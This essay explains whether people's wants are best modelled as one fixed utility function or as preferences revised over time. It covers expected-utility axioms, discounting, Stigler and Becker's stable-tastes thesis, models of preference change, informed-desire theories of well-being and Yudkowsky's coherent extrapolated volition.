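# Human preferences as a process of revision or a fixed utility function

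## Preferences, utility functions and the place of time

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe what people want, and some AI safety researchers use them to model the wants a machine should serve. The dispute is whether one fixed function can describe what a person or a civilisation wants, or whether people discover, argue over and revise their wants over time.

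A woman who inherits some money at 25 can spend it on ten years of touring with a band or save it for a house and a pension. At 25 she prefers touring, though she understands what pensions are for. At 50, with the money gone, she prefers saving and would undo her choice if she could. She has ranked the same two lives in opposite orders, so it is unclear which one she wants. Perhaps she wanted security all along and was too young to notice, or perhaps at 50 she has forgotten how good the touring was. Each ranking might be right for the age at which she holds it, in which case somebody has to weigh one against the other. Or there may have been no fact at 25 about what she would want at 50, because that preference had yet to form in the years between.

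A country can end up in the same position. One generation floods a valley to make electricity, and two generations later most citizens would rather have the valley. Here both the population and its preferences have changed. Citizens also disagree at any given time, so any claim about what "the country" wants requires a way to combine their preferences.

### Preferences and their gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person or group ranks one thing above another. Someone who likes tea has a preference only if she likes it more than something else, such as coffee. Much depends on how the options are described. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks, for example, depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one. The numbers in a utility function once stood for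 amounts of pleasure, but since the economist Vilfredo Pareto's work in the early twentieth century, most economists have treated the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down.

Two properties make a ranking orderly enough to be represented by numbers. The first is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. People's rankings plainly have gaps. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, which the person could find by learning more or thinking harder. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing settles in advance which one she will arrive at. A few may be impossible to fill. The encyclopedia's example is someone who has to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda and cannot. Much of the argument about fixed and changing wants depends on how common each kind of gap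 is. If every gap in the 25-year-old's ranking can be filled in only one way, she can discover a complete ranking that already exists, but if many can be filled in several ways, she has to create it.

Defining preference as whatever a person would choose guarantees completeness, since she must choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists don't define it this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made that judgement.

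The other property is transitivity, which means that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The standard argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A. A dealer offers her C for A plus ten cents, then B for C plus ten cents, then A for B plus ten cents, and she accepts each time because each trade looks like an improvement. She has then paid thirty cents and owns the same stamp she started with.

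Transitivity constrains a person's ranking at a single moment, so her preferences can change every day without violating it. A collector who prefers A on Monday, B on Tuesday and A again on Wednesday can also pay to trade her way back to where she started, yet her ranking on each day is transitive.

### From a ranking to a number

With a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are all that a utility function needs. The numbers then carry only the order, so 1, 2, 3 does as well as 1, 50, 51. To express how much more she wants one thing than another, a person has to rank gambles as well as sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 what that takes. Their axioms apply to rankings of gambles with known odds, and there are two more besides completeness and transitivity:

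- Continuity: if a person ranks three outcomes as worst, middling and best, there is some mix of chances of the worst and the best that she finds exactly as good as the middling one for certain.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a gamble between B and C at least as good as a gamble between A and C at the same odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that she ranks gambles by their expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of *u* over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

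The numbers are simple to find in principle. Suppose the best outcome for the young musician is a lasting career on stage, the worst is ending up broke with no career, and the middle one is a steady job teaching music. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. We then vary the odds of a gamble between those two until she has no preference between the gamble and the certain teaching job. If that happens at a 70% chance of the stage career and a 30% chance of going broke, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the teaching job gets 0.7.

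The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the teaching job would get 3.8, and nothing about her would be different. The numbers therefore cannot be compared across people. Two people can both give an outcome 0.7 when one person's scale runs from misery to bliss and the other's from bad to slightly less bad. Nor can the numbers be compared between a woman at 25 and the same woman at 50 if her rankings differ, because each ranking has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

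People object to both of the added axioms. Continuity seems to imply that a person should accept some small risk of death for ten dollars. Many say they would never do this, though they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries such a risk. The objection to independence is stronger. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that work roughly as follows, with one ticket drawn from a hundred. In the first, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain money. In the second, she can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and many choose the $2,500. The second choice is the first with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so under independence the preference should not flip. No function of the required kind can represent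 the preferences of people who choose this way, at least if "nothing" counts as the same outcome in both choices.

### Where time comes in

None of the four axioms includes a date. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that wants spread over time raise problems, and they avoided them by placing all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. This simplification is harmless for a choice between holidays, but it leaves out the passage of time, which is central to the case of the woman with the inheritance.

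A richer treatment puts dates on the outcomes but judges them all from one standpoint. The usual formula goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937:

V = v / (1 + r)^t

Here *v* is what a good would be worth if it arrived immediately, *t* is the delay, *r* is the discount rate, and *V* is what the delayed good is worth now. At 5% a year, a good that would be worth 100 immediately is worth about 61 if it arrives in ten years. The value of a whole life is the sum of such terms. The rate makes a large difference over long periods, which is why people argue about it in climate policy. A harm of $1 million a century from now counts for about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, and about $7,600 at 5%.

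This is exponential discounting, which does not fit some plausible choices. Many people would choose one apple today over two tomorrow. Asked today to choose between one apple in 50 days and two in 51, the same people may well prefer the two. Exponential discounting doesn't allow both preferences. If two apples discounted by one day are worth less than one apple now, then two in 51 days must be worth less than one in 50, because the extra 50 days reduce both values by the same factor. A discount rate that falls as the delay grows allows both preferences, and psychologists have proposed "hyperbolic" formulas of that kind.

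This person gave both answers on the same day, and one unchanging ranking of dated apples can contain them both, so they do not by themselves imply that she will change her mind on day 50 and take the single apple. That prediction also requires the assumption that her impatience moves with the calendar, so that she always gives special weight to rewards available now. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, made this assumption explicit and asked when a plan that looks best today will still look best when the time comes to carry it out, a property now known as time consistency. If the weight a person gives to a reward depends only on how far off it is, her plans are time consistent only if she discounts exponentially.

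The apple answers do not settle whether people actually reverse themselves in this way. *Four days later in Cincinnati* gave people the same kind of choice twice, once several weeks before the smaller sum of money was due and once immediately before. If people grew more impatient as the smaller sum drew near, more of them should have switched to it than to the larger, later one, but switches in the two directions were equally likely. These choices involved money over a matter of weeks, so they are weak evidence about how preferences change over a lifetime, but they do weaken the inference from the apple answers to a predictable change of mind.

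The last treatment gives a person a separate ranking at each date. Shefrin (2025) points out in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* that a person with a single lifetime function evaluates trade-offs at seventy exactly as she did at twenty. Strotz thought this did not match the behavior he saw. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and academics had nine months' salary spread over twelve, apparently to restrict their own later choices. Separate functions need not conflict. An exponential discounter strictly has a new function every day, because the future is a little closer, but all of these functions rank the remaining options in the same order. Functions conflict when their rankings differ, as they do for the woman at 25 and at 50. Date-by-date rankings can easily describe her case, but they do not settle which ranking should take priority.

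### Changes of belief and changes of value

A belief-driven change is a change of preference caused only by a change in what someone believes. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop buying it once she no longer thinks so, even though she cares about her teeth as much as before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalized this in 1977. In his account, each complete way the world could be has a fixed value for her, and the value of any ordinary option is the average value of the worlds in which it comes true, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. New information changes the probabilities but not the values of the worlds. A fixed utility function is therefore compatible with large visible changes in preference, even a complete reversal of her ranking of toothpastes, careers or governments.

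A basic change is a change in what someone values that no change of belief explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who simply grows tired of her favourite mustard, brand A, and comes to like brand C better. If she used to rank brand B between the two, her new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A. Her new preference for C over A does not determine which, so she may still have to revise the rest of her ranking.

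There are decent reasons to think basic preferences change. Appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones, most people remember losing their childhood pleasures, and efforts to refine one's taste are hard to explain if taste can't change. None of this is conclusive, and the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could explain even addiction and fashion. For the woman with the inheritance, the test would be to give her at 25 everything she knows at 50 and see whether her ranking then matches the one she holds at 50. Nobody can run that test, and the years that brought her the information may also have altered what she cares about.

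### Three claims in one sentence

"People have a utility function" can be a claim about representation, meaning that some function fits what they do. This claim is easy to satisfy, because whenever a choice breaks an axiom, one can describe the options more finely until it no longer does. Allais's gambler, for example, can treat "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". One can also write the date of the choice into the option. "Touring, as judged at 25" and "touring, as judged at 50" then become different things, and the woman never contradicts herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that a theory which can accommodate any behaviour in this way is empty as a standard of rationality. Sometimes a function fits without redescribing the options. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* proves that, in one popular model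 of people whose tastes change, their spending is exactly what some single unchanging utility function would have produced, so an observer who saw only their purchases could not tell the difference.

The sentence can also be a factual claim that people have one stable ranking that guides them through life. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only what follows if a ranking obeys the axioms. Settling it requires evidence about real people.

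Or it can be a claim about how to treat people, that others ought to serve them as if they had one stable function, whatever they are like. Samuelson rejected this claim in the paper that introduced the discounting formula, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". The claim still has defenders. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post about AI safety, separates the idea that utility functions are a useful model of people from the idea that a person's values would converge on one after enough reflection. In the comments, one reader suggests that since nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, little is lost by approximating them with a consistent set. Another replies that he loves his children far more than chocolate but, at any given moment, is much more likely to be fed up with them, so a machine that trusted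 his steadier preference would serve him the chocolate. This objection seems fair, because making a person's wants consistent means deciding which of them to overrule, and consistency alone is a poor guide to that decision.

There are four competing views of the individual case. Economists who take the fixed-taste view think the woman's basic preferences are the same at 25 and 50, while her information, skills, circumstances and the prices she faces change. On the ideal-reflection view, she really wants what she would want if she were fully informed and had reflected well, and she may be wrong about this at either age or both. Defenders of the many-selves view give her a different utility function at each age and look for a rule to weigh them against each other. On the process view, she forms her preferences partly by choosing, arguing and living with the results, so at 25 there was no complete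 ranking for her or anyone else to find.

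## The view that tastes stay fixed and circumstances change

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. He treated this as a change in the person's tastes, as most people would. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, explained the same example without any change of taste.

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually say to end an argument that has come down to taste. Stigler and Becker gave their title another meaning. They wrote that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They were claiming both that tastes are stable over time and that they are alike between people. Defending one lasting utility function requires only the first claim.

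### How listening makes music cheaper

In the model, people do not get utility directly from the things they buy. They combine goods, time and skill to make what they really want, which in this case is the appreciation of music:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

S = h(past M, E)

Utility *U* depends on music appreciation, *M*, and on everything else, *Z*. Appreciation depends on the hours spent listening, *t*, and on acquired skill, *S*, which in turn depends on education, *E*, and on how much music the person has appreciated in the past. Listening therefore adds to *S*, and a more skilled listener gets more out of each hour, but the function *U* never changes.

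Suppose an hour of a woman's time is worth $20, and as a beginner she gets one unit of music appreciation from an hour of listening. Each unit then costs her $20. Some years later, she is skilled enough to get two units from an hour, so each costs her $10. She now consumes more appreciation, just as people buy more of other goods when the price falls. Her friends see a growing passion for music, but her utility function has not changed.

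Her hours of listening may or may not rise. Say she used to consume 10 units a month, which took 10 hours. If she wants 15 units at the new price of half an hour each, she needs only 7.5 hours. If she wants 30, she needs 15 hours. Her hours rise only if halving the price more than doubles the amount she wants, which economists call elastic demand.

These prices leave out the value of the skill that listening builds. That skill will save her time later, so Stigler and Becker subtract the value of the saved time from the price. If a unit of appreciation now will save a beginner $6 worth of time over the rest of her life, its real price to her is $14. The saving shrinks towards zero as her remaining years run out, which gives the young more reason to listen than the old.

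Stigler and Becker use the same idea to explain why the young adapt faster when a country's economy changes. Older people have skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones, so the two groups can behave differently even if their preferences are identical.

This partly explains the woman who spent her inheritance on touring at 25 and at 50 wishes she had saved it. Ten years of touring from the age of 25 would build skills she could use for decades, whereas if she started at 50, she would have much less time to use them. The same utility function can therefore favour touring at 25 and saving at 50. But her age at 50 can't explain why she regrets what she did at 25. If her tastes have not changed, she must have since learned something she wishes she had known then.

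### Heroin and the demand for euphoria

Stigler and Becker call an addiction "beneficial" if past consumption builds up skill, as with music, and "harmful" if it reduces skill. Their example of a harmful addiction is heroin. In their model, people use heroin to produce a commodity called euphoria, and the more euphoria a user has had, the less she gets from the next dose.

Suppose a dose of heroin at first gives a user 10 units of euphoria and a year later gives her 5. Each unit now costs twice as much, so she cuts back from 10 units to 8. But she needs 1.6 doses to get 8 units, so she uses 60% more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though her tastes haven't changed. If the higher price had cut her demand to 4 units, she would need only 0.8 of a dose, and her use would have fallen. In the model, heroin use grows because demand for euphoria responds weakly to price. The common explanation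 reverses this cause and effect, with addiction making users insensitive to price.

Stigler and Becker concluded from this that taxing a harmful drug or jailing its dealers mainly makes addicts poorer, because they go on buying nearly as much. They also concluded that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences of heroin and took it anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped her. The second conclusion depends heavily on fixed tastes, because if heroin changes what she values, her preferences before the first dose no longer determine what is good for her afterwards.

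Price data can't easily decide between the two accounts, since both imply that addicts respond weakly to price. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) argue from biology instead. They take preferences to be mental states in the brain, and heroin sometimes interferes with the brain so strongly that it would be surprising if every basic preference stayed the same. Growing up and pregnancy may also change basic preferences, and Stigler and Becker gave no reason to think otherwise. Anyone who wants to know what heroin users themselves value has to take this objection seriously, though an economist who uses "preference" only as shorthand for patterns of behaviour can ignore it.

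### Why avoid changes of taste?

Stigler and Becker defended their thesis as the more useful assumption, since they did not think they could prove it directly. They argued that a change of taste can "explain" anything. If hat sales fall, one can say that people have gone off hats, and if sales rise, that people have come to like them. An explanation based on prices and incomes can turn out to be wrong, since people generally buy less of a thing when its price goes up. They wrote that assumptions of unstable tastes had been "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

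Stigler and Becker tried the method on advertising and fashion, which look like the hardest cases. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker replied that an advertiser makes the consumer believe, rightly or wrongly, that the product gives her more of something she already wanted, such as prestige. They explained fashion by a constant desire for social distinction. A new coat provides distinction only while few people have one, so fashionable people have to keep adopting new styles. Unlike the claim that tastes change, this explanation predicts more fashion in clothes than in car pistons, which nobody sees, and more attention to fashion in rich countries than in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both.

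They even objected to treating impatience as a stable taste. If a person cares more about her consumption in a given year as that year approaches, her taste for it is shifting, so consistently stable tastes imply a discount rate of zero. Few economists accepted this conclusion, and Samuelson's discounting formula is still the standard one.

All this is a good reason for economists to look for a change in price or information before blaming taste, because those who do will find things that others miss. It is a weaker reason to believe that tastes never change, since a useful assumption can be false. Stigler and Becker themselves said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Many economists nevertheless treated the question as settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely stopped discussing preference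 change after 1977, and Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, finds that economists still mostly ignore it.

### Preferences that follow beliefs

Jeffrey's model of belief-driven change works through conditional preferences, which are the preferences a person would have if she accepted some statement as true. If *A* is the statement, the value she would give to an option *X* after accepting it is

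U_A(X) = U(A and X)

where *U* is her value function before she learns anything. Suppose a man values a sunny holiday in Florida at 10, a holiday in a hurricane at −20 and staying at home at 0. He puts the chance of a hurricane at 10%, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and he wants to go. Conditional on a hurricane, though, he already ranks staying at home above going. When he learns that a hurricane is coming, that conditional ranking becomes his actual one. He has reversed his preference, but the three values he started with are the same as before.

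Jeffrey's model has two limits. It covers only statements that a person comes to accept as certain, though it is easy to extend to changes in probability. If a forecast raises the chance of a hurricane to 40%, the trip is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the man stays at home without being certain of anything. More seriously, the values of complete possible worlds are fixed by assumption, so the model can describe preference changes caused by changes in belief but can't provide evidence that all preference changes are of that kind.

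On one variant of the fixed-taste view, people have lasting tastes but do not fully know them. *Preference Discovery* describes a person who wrongly thinks she dislikes celeriac until someone talks her into trying it. Psychologists have found that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. For the woman with the inheritance, ten years of touring was neither when she was 25, so she could easily have been wrong about how much she would like it. That would explain her regret. But this explanation requires her to have had a definite taste for a life she had never led, which is harder to believe than a definite taste for celeriac.

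Information can also change a person without working as evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all interest in parties. The letter contains no news about parties. It directly affects what she values, much as an injury might, so the change is a basic one even though it began with a new belief. A fixed-taste theorist therefore has to show that the news bears on whether the old option still gives her what she wanted from it, not just that the news came before the change.

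### Paying for changes of mind

Another argument for one lasting utility function is that people who lack one can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose the stamp collector, whose favourite changes daily between A and B, pays ten cents each day to swap for her current favourite. After a fortnight she has paid $1.40 and owns the stamp she started with. On any day, she would agree that it would have been better to have the same stamp and another $1.40. By this argument, her switching is irrational and she should keep to one ranking.

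The money pump argument also applies here, but with less force than against a circular ranking. Someone with a circular ranking of three stamps can't use it to choose one, because she prefers another to whichever she picks. A person whose preferences switch daily doesn't have this problem, because she can choose by her current ranking. She may lose money on her trades, but she has only changed her mind, like a man who buys an umbrella on Monday when he expects rain and sells it at a loss on Tuesday when he expects sunshine.

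She may not even have lost anything. If she likes having her favourite stamp on the desk, she has paid $1.40 for fourteen days of enjoyment. Drivers pay a garage to fit winter tyres every autumn and remove them every spring, and nobody thinks they are irrational. The swaps are a pure loss only if having the stamp for a day is worth nothing to her.

She can also protect herself by looking ahead. If she knows on Monday that she will want stamp A back on Tuesday, she can work out that a day with stamp B will cost her twenty cents and decide whether it's worth it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the money pump works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever has happened before. She may well refuse if she remembers last week's swaps.

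All that remains of the argument is that frequent switching is expensive for people who don't foresee it. They have a reason to plan for their own changes of mind, but they can do that without keeping the same tastes. The argument hardly applies to the woman with the inheritance. She changed her ranking once in 25 years, so a dealer could charge her for only one swap.

### A function that fits every life

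A defender of one lasting function can also define it so that no behaviour could count as evidence against it. The options are whole histories, each recording everything that happens to a person from birth to death. The function assigns 1 to every history in which she acts, at each point, exactly as she would in fact act there, and 0 to all the others. She therefore maximises it whatever she does. For the collector, a fortnight of swaps at a cost of $1.40 gets a 1, while keeping stamp A and the money gets a 0, so by this measure the dealer left her better off.

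The construction works because its options are histories. To catch someone contradicting herself, we need to see her rank the same two options in opposite ways. She never faces the same pair twice, because each history includes its dates and everything that came before. The ranking is also complete and transitive, as is any ranking derived from numbers, because we assigned the numbers first and ranked the histories by them.

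It is also why the function is useless. Suppose we want to predict whether the collector will swap again on Friday. One function gives 1 to histories in which she swaps, and another gives 1 to histories in which she refuses. Both fit everything she has done so far, so we can't tell which is hers until Friday. If she asks for advice, we can tell her only to do whatever she is going to do. She can never make a mistake, because if she had acted differently, her function would have been different too. A theorem by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker is more informative, because it recovers a single ranking only for people whose preferences favour the status quo by shifting towards whatever they now have.

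Stigler and Becker's utility function is much better than a function over histories, because they limited what could go into it. In their theory, music appreciation comes from time and skill, skill comes from past listening, and demand falls as prices rise. But they could add a new commodity whenever they needed one, and nobody can directly observe commodities such as euphoria or distinction. With enough of these additions, their theory would become as empty as the function over histories.

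In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely a theorist may divide the options. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing out of fear would be cowardly. These preferences go in a circle, unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may therefore treat the two ways of staying at home as different if it is rational to care about cowardice.

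Under this rule, we can't make the woman's preferences consistent just by treating "touring, as judged at 25" and "touring, as judged at 50" as separate outcomes. The date alone is a poor reason to prefer either. If she became poor or had children in the meantime, that might be a good reason, but we would have to explain why. We can't derive that explanation from the mathematics of utility functions, so Broome's limit keeps the theory from being empty only by relying on judgements about what is worth caring about.

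### Models in which values can change

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, tests the fixed-taste view by comparing what can vary in three models. In the first, a person's preferences change only because she receives new information. In the second, her prior beliefs can also change, but her basic desires stay fixed in both models. In the third, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, her basic desires can change too.

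The woman with the inheritance shows what the third model adds. Suppose that at 25 she gives touring a value of 3 for its own sake and financial security a value of 1. She thinks she has a 20% chance of becoming secure if she tours and a 90% chance if she saves. Touring is then worth 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2, and saving is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. No change in her beliefs about security can reverse this ranking. Even if she were certain that touring would leave her insecure and saving would make her secure, touring would still be worth 3 and saving only 1. But if the value she puts on security rises to 10 while her beliefs stay the same, touring is worth 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 and saving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she prefers saving.

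A fixed-taste theorist can answer that the 3 was never basic, because it depended on her beliefs about life on the road, which turned out to be lonelier than she expected. That may be true of her, but a general defense has to find such a belief behind every change of preference, even when people report that they learned nothing new. Bradley objects that assuming these hidden beliefs can be as ad hoc as assuming the changes of taste they are meant to replace, and no better supported by evidence. Stigler and Becker's strongest complaint against explaining behavior by changes of taste therefore also applies to their own explanations.

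Keeping tastes fixed also makes the theory more complex. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List point out that every finer division of the options gives a person more things to have beliefs and preferences about. For the theory to work, people would have to hold implausibly many of both. In Dietrich and List's alternative model, each option has many features, and a person's preferences depend only on those that matter to her at the time. The woman could know exactly how pensions work at 25 and not care, then come to care by 50 without learning anything new about them.

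Models with changing values also have a weakness: they can fit too much. Bradley's third model can describe anything his first two can, and it rules out very little if nothing limits when basic desires change. Bradley seems content with this. In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as something that follows mechanically from fixed desires and new information. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism* (2013), calls Bradley's model unrealistic and thinks it omits an important way that preferences change. Strohmaier and Messerli are sure that basic preferences do change, but they concede that in 1977 no model of such change was as rigorous as the fixed-taste ones, and that the newer models are still underdeveloped.

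Experiments haven't settled the question. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), which shares its title with Stigler and Becker's paper, used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities and then measured their risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence. The results for risk and competitiveness were consistent with stable preferences that respond to circumstances, while confidence seemed to depend on past experience. The confidence result is weak evidence against fixed tastes, because confidence is at least partly a belief about one's own ability, and past experience is what builds skill in the music model.

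In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Emmett (2006) imagined how Frank Knight would have answered Stigler and Becker. Knight, an economist who had taught Stigler at Chicago, died five years before their article appeared. Emmett's title drops the "non" from theirs to say that tastes are open to argument. Knight thought that people look for better wants as well as for ways to satisfy the ones they have. When the woman asks herself at 25 whether touring deserves ten years of her life, she may want to know what her time is worth and how good a musician she could become. She may also want to know whether she is right to care so little about security, which she can't learn from prices. Stigler and Becker could fairly reply that they set out to explain what people choose, and that her question is outside the scope of their work.

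## The view that ideal reflection would settle what we want

At 25, the woman with the inheritance wonders whether she is right to care so little about security. The ideal-reflection view holds that her question already has an answer, which she would reach with full information and sound reflection. Her present wants roughly approximate that answer, and some of them may be badly wrong. If the answer is fixed, one utility function could describe it, even though she has never acted on it and couldn't write it down.

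Stigler and Becker looked for a stable ranking of preferences behind the choices people actually make. The ideal-reflection view puts a stable ranking at the end of a process of reflection that nobody completes. Evidence that people change their minds hardly counts against this view, because they may be correcting their preferences as they reflect.

### From actual wants to informed wants

The simplest theory of what is good for a person is that it is whatever she wants. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers moved away from this theory. Someone may want a strong drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so we should ask what she would want if she knew them. She would also have to know about the alternatives and be able to understand what she had learned. Even that may not be enough, because a description of two films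 won't tell her how each would affect her. She would need to have seen both and, by the same reasoning, to have lived every life open to her. She would also have to reason correctly from her ends to the means.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits the basic idea behind this view partly to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people acquainted with both of two options to judge between them. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt turned it into a test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts about something they want or dislike, and the desire or aversion is rational if it survives. Suppose a man hates all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he keeps reminding himself how few dogs bite and the aversion fades, it was irrational. Brandt liked the test partly because nobody tells the person what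 they ought to like, but this also means that a cruel desire counts as rational if the facts don't dislodge it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, described a tourist called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes. The theory that he should have whatever a fully informed Lonnie would want for himself fails because the two are in different situations. A fully informed Lonnie already knows what is wrong and has no use for a doctor, but the real Lonnie could use one. In Shemmer's example, a labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and may long for a hard mathematical problem, which would be no use to the labourer.

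Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. If A is the actual person and A+ is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning, then

x is good for A if and only if A+, thinking about A's situation, would want A to want x.

According to Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, facts about the actual Lonnie, such as how he is disposed to react, make this true even though no A+ exists. So an answer can exist before anybody has done the reflecting.

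Shemmer objects that Railton never explains how A+ should decide what to want for A. If A+ wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for A, we would conclude that A+ was cruel, not that hard labour was good for A. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but a benevolent adviser is one who wants what is good for A, which is what we were trying to define. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either can't easily give people a reason to follow it or is circular. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the adviser model as an account of reasons that connect with a person's own motives, because the advice depends closely on her actual psychology. The circularity is probably acceptable to someone who only wants guidance, since she already has a rough idea of what it is to wish a person well. It is a more serious problem for defining her good entirely in terms of informed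 wants.

Brandt and Railton could both allow that two fully informed people would want different things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith also treated the idealized self as an adviser rather than a model to imitate, but he argued that something is desirable only if every possible person whose desires were beyond reasoned criticism would want it. Otherwise, he thought, what is desirable would depend on which desires people happened to start with.

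### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity to work out what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". He uses "extrapolating" for working out Fred's volition from his request.

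The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, if they thought faster, if they were more like the people they wish they were, and if they had "grown up farther together". The third condition applies in an example where Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it. The fourth condition would require the AI to model how people argue with and influence each other, since nobody grows up in isolation.

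Yudkowsky expected the results to be messy, and he proposed three rough measures of the mess:

- Spread is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way for the AI to narrow it down.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would accept a short-distance volition as soon as he heard it, while a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him.

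A wish is "coherent" when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement to counter it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

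If humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky intended this as a starting procedure. Its main task would be to work out what procedure people would want in its place, which might be a constitution or no AI at all. In the same paper, he had second thoughts about the rules on blocking and consensus, because he worried that humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt if every change to the procedure needed broad agreement.

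People who hold this view value it mainly because it allows for moral error. Yudkowsky pointed out that many people alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he asked whether later generations would find our own customs just as barbaric. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of ancient Greeks who might have asked a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A list of liberal democratic values written today could look as regrettable in a million years. Extrapolation is meant to find such mistakes early, so that, in Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The view also explains why a pill that made murder seem right to someone would not make it right. What she ought to do depends on where her reflection would lead, and the pill has not changed that.

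Yudkowsky did not want people to act on their guesses about what others would want after ideal reflection. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, the friend's answer should be final, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. An AI would need different precautions, but the same worry surely applies to any machine whose extrapolations nobody can check.

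### Whether one adviser could know every life

An adviser who has to compare touring with saving must know what each life is like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that a single adviser has no good way to find out. Descriptions aren't enough, because people learn some things only by living through them. The adviser could live the two lives in turn and remember both, but a quiet life in a small town is a different experience for someone who remembers ten years on stage. If it instead forgot each life before starting the next, it would have to recover all the memories at once to compare them, and it is unclear why its reaction then should have more authority than its reactions while living each life.

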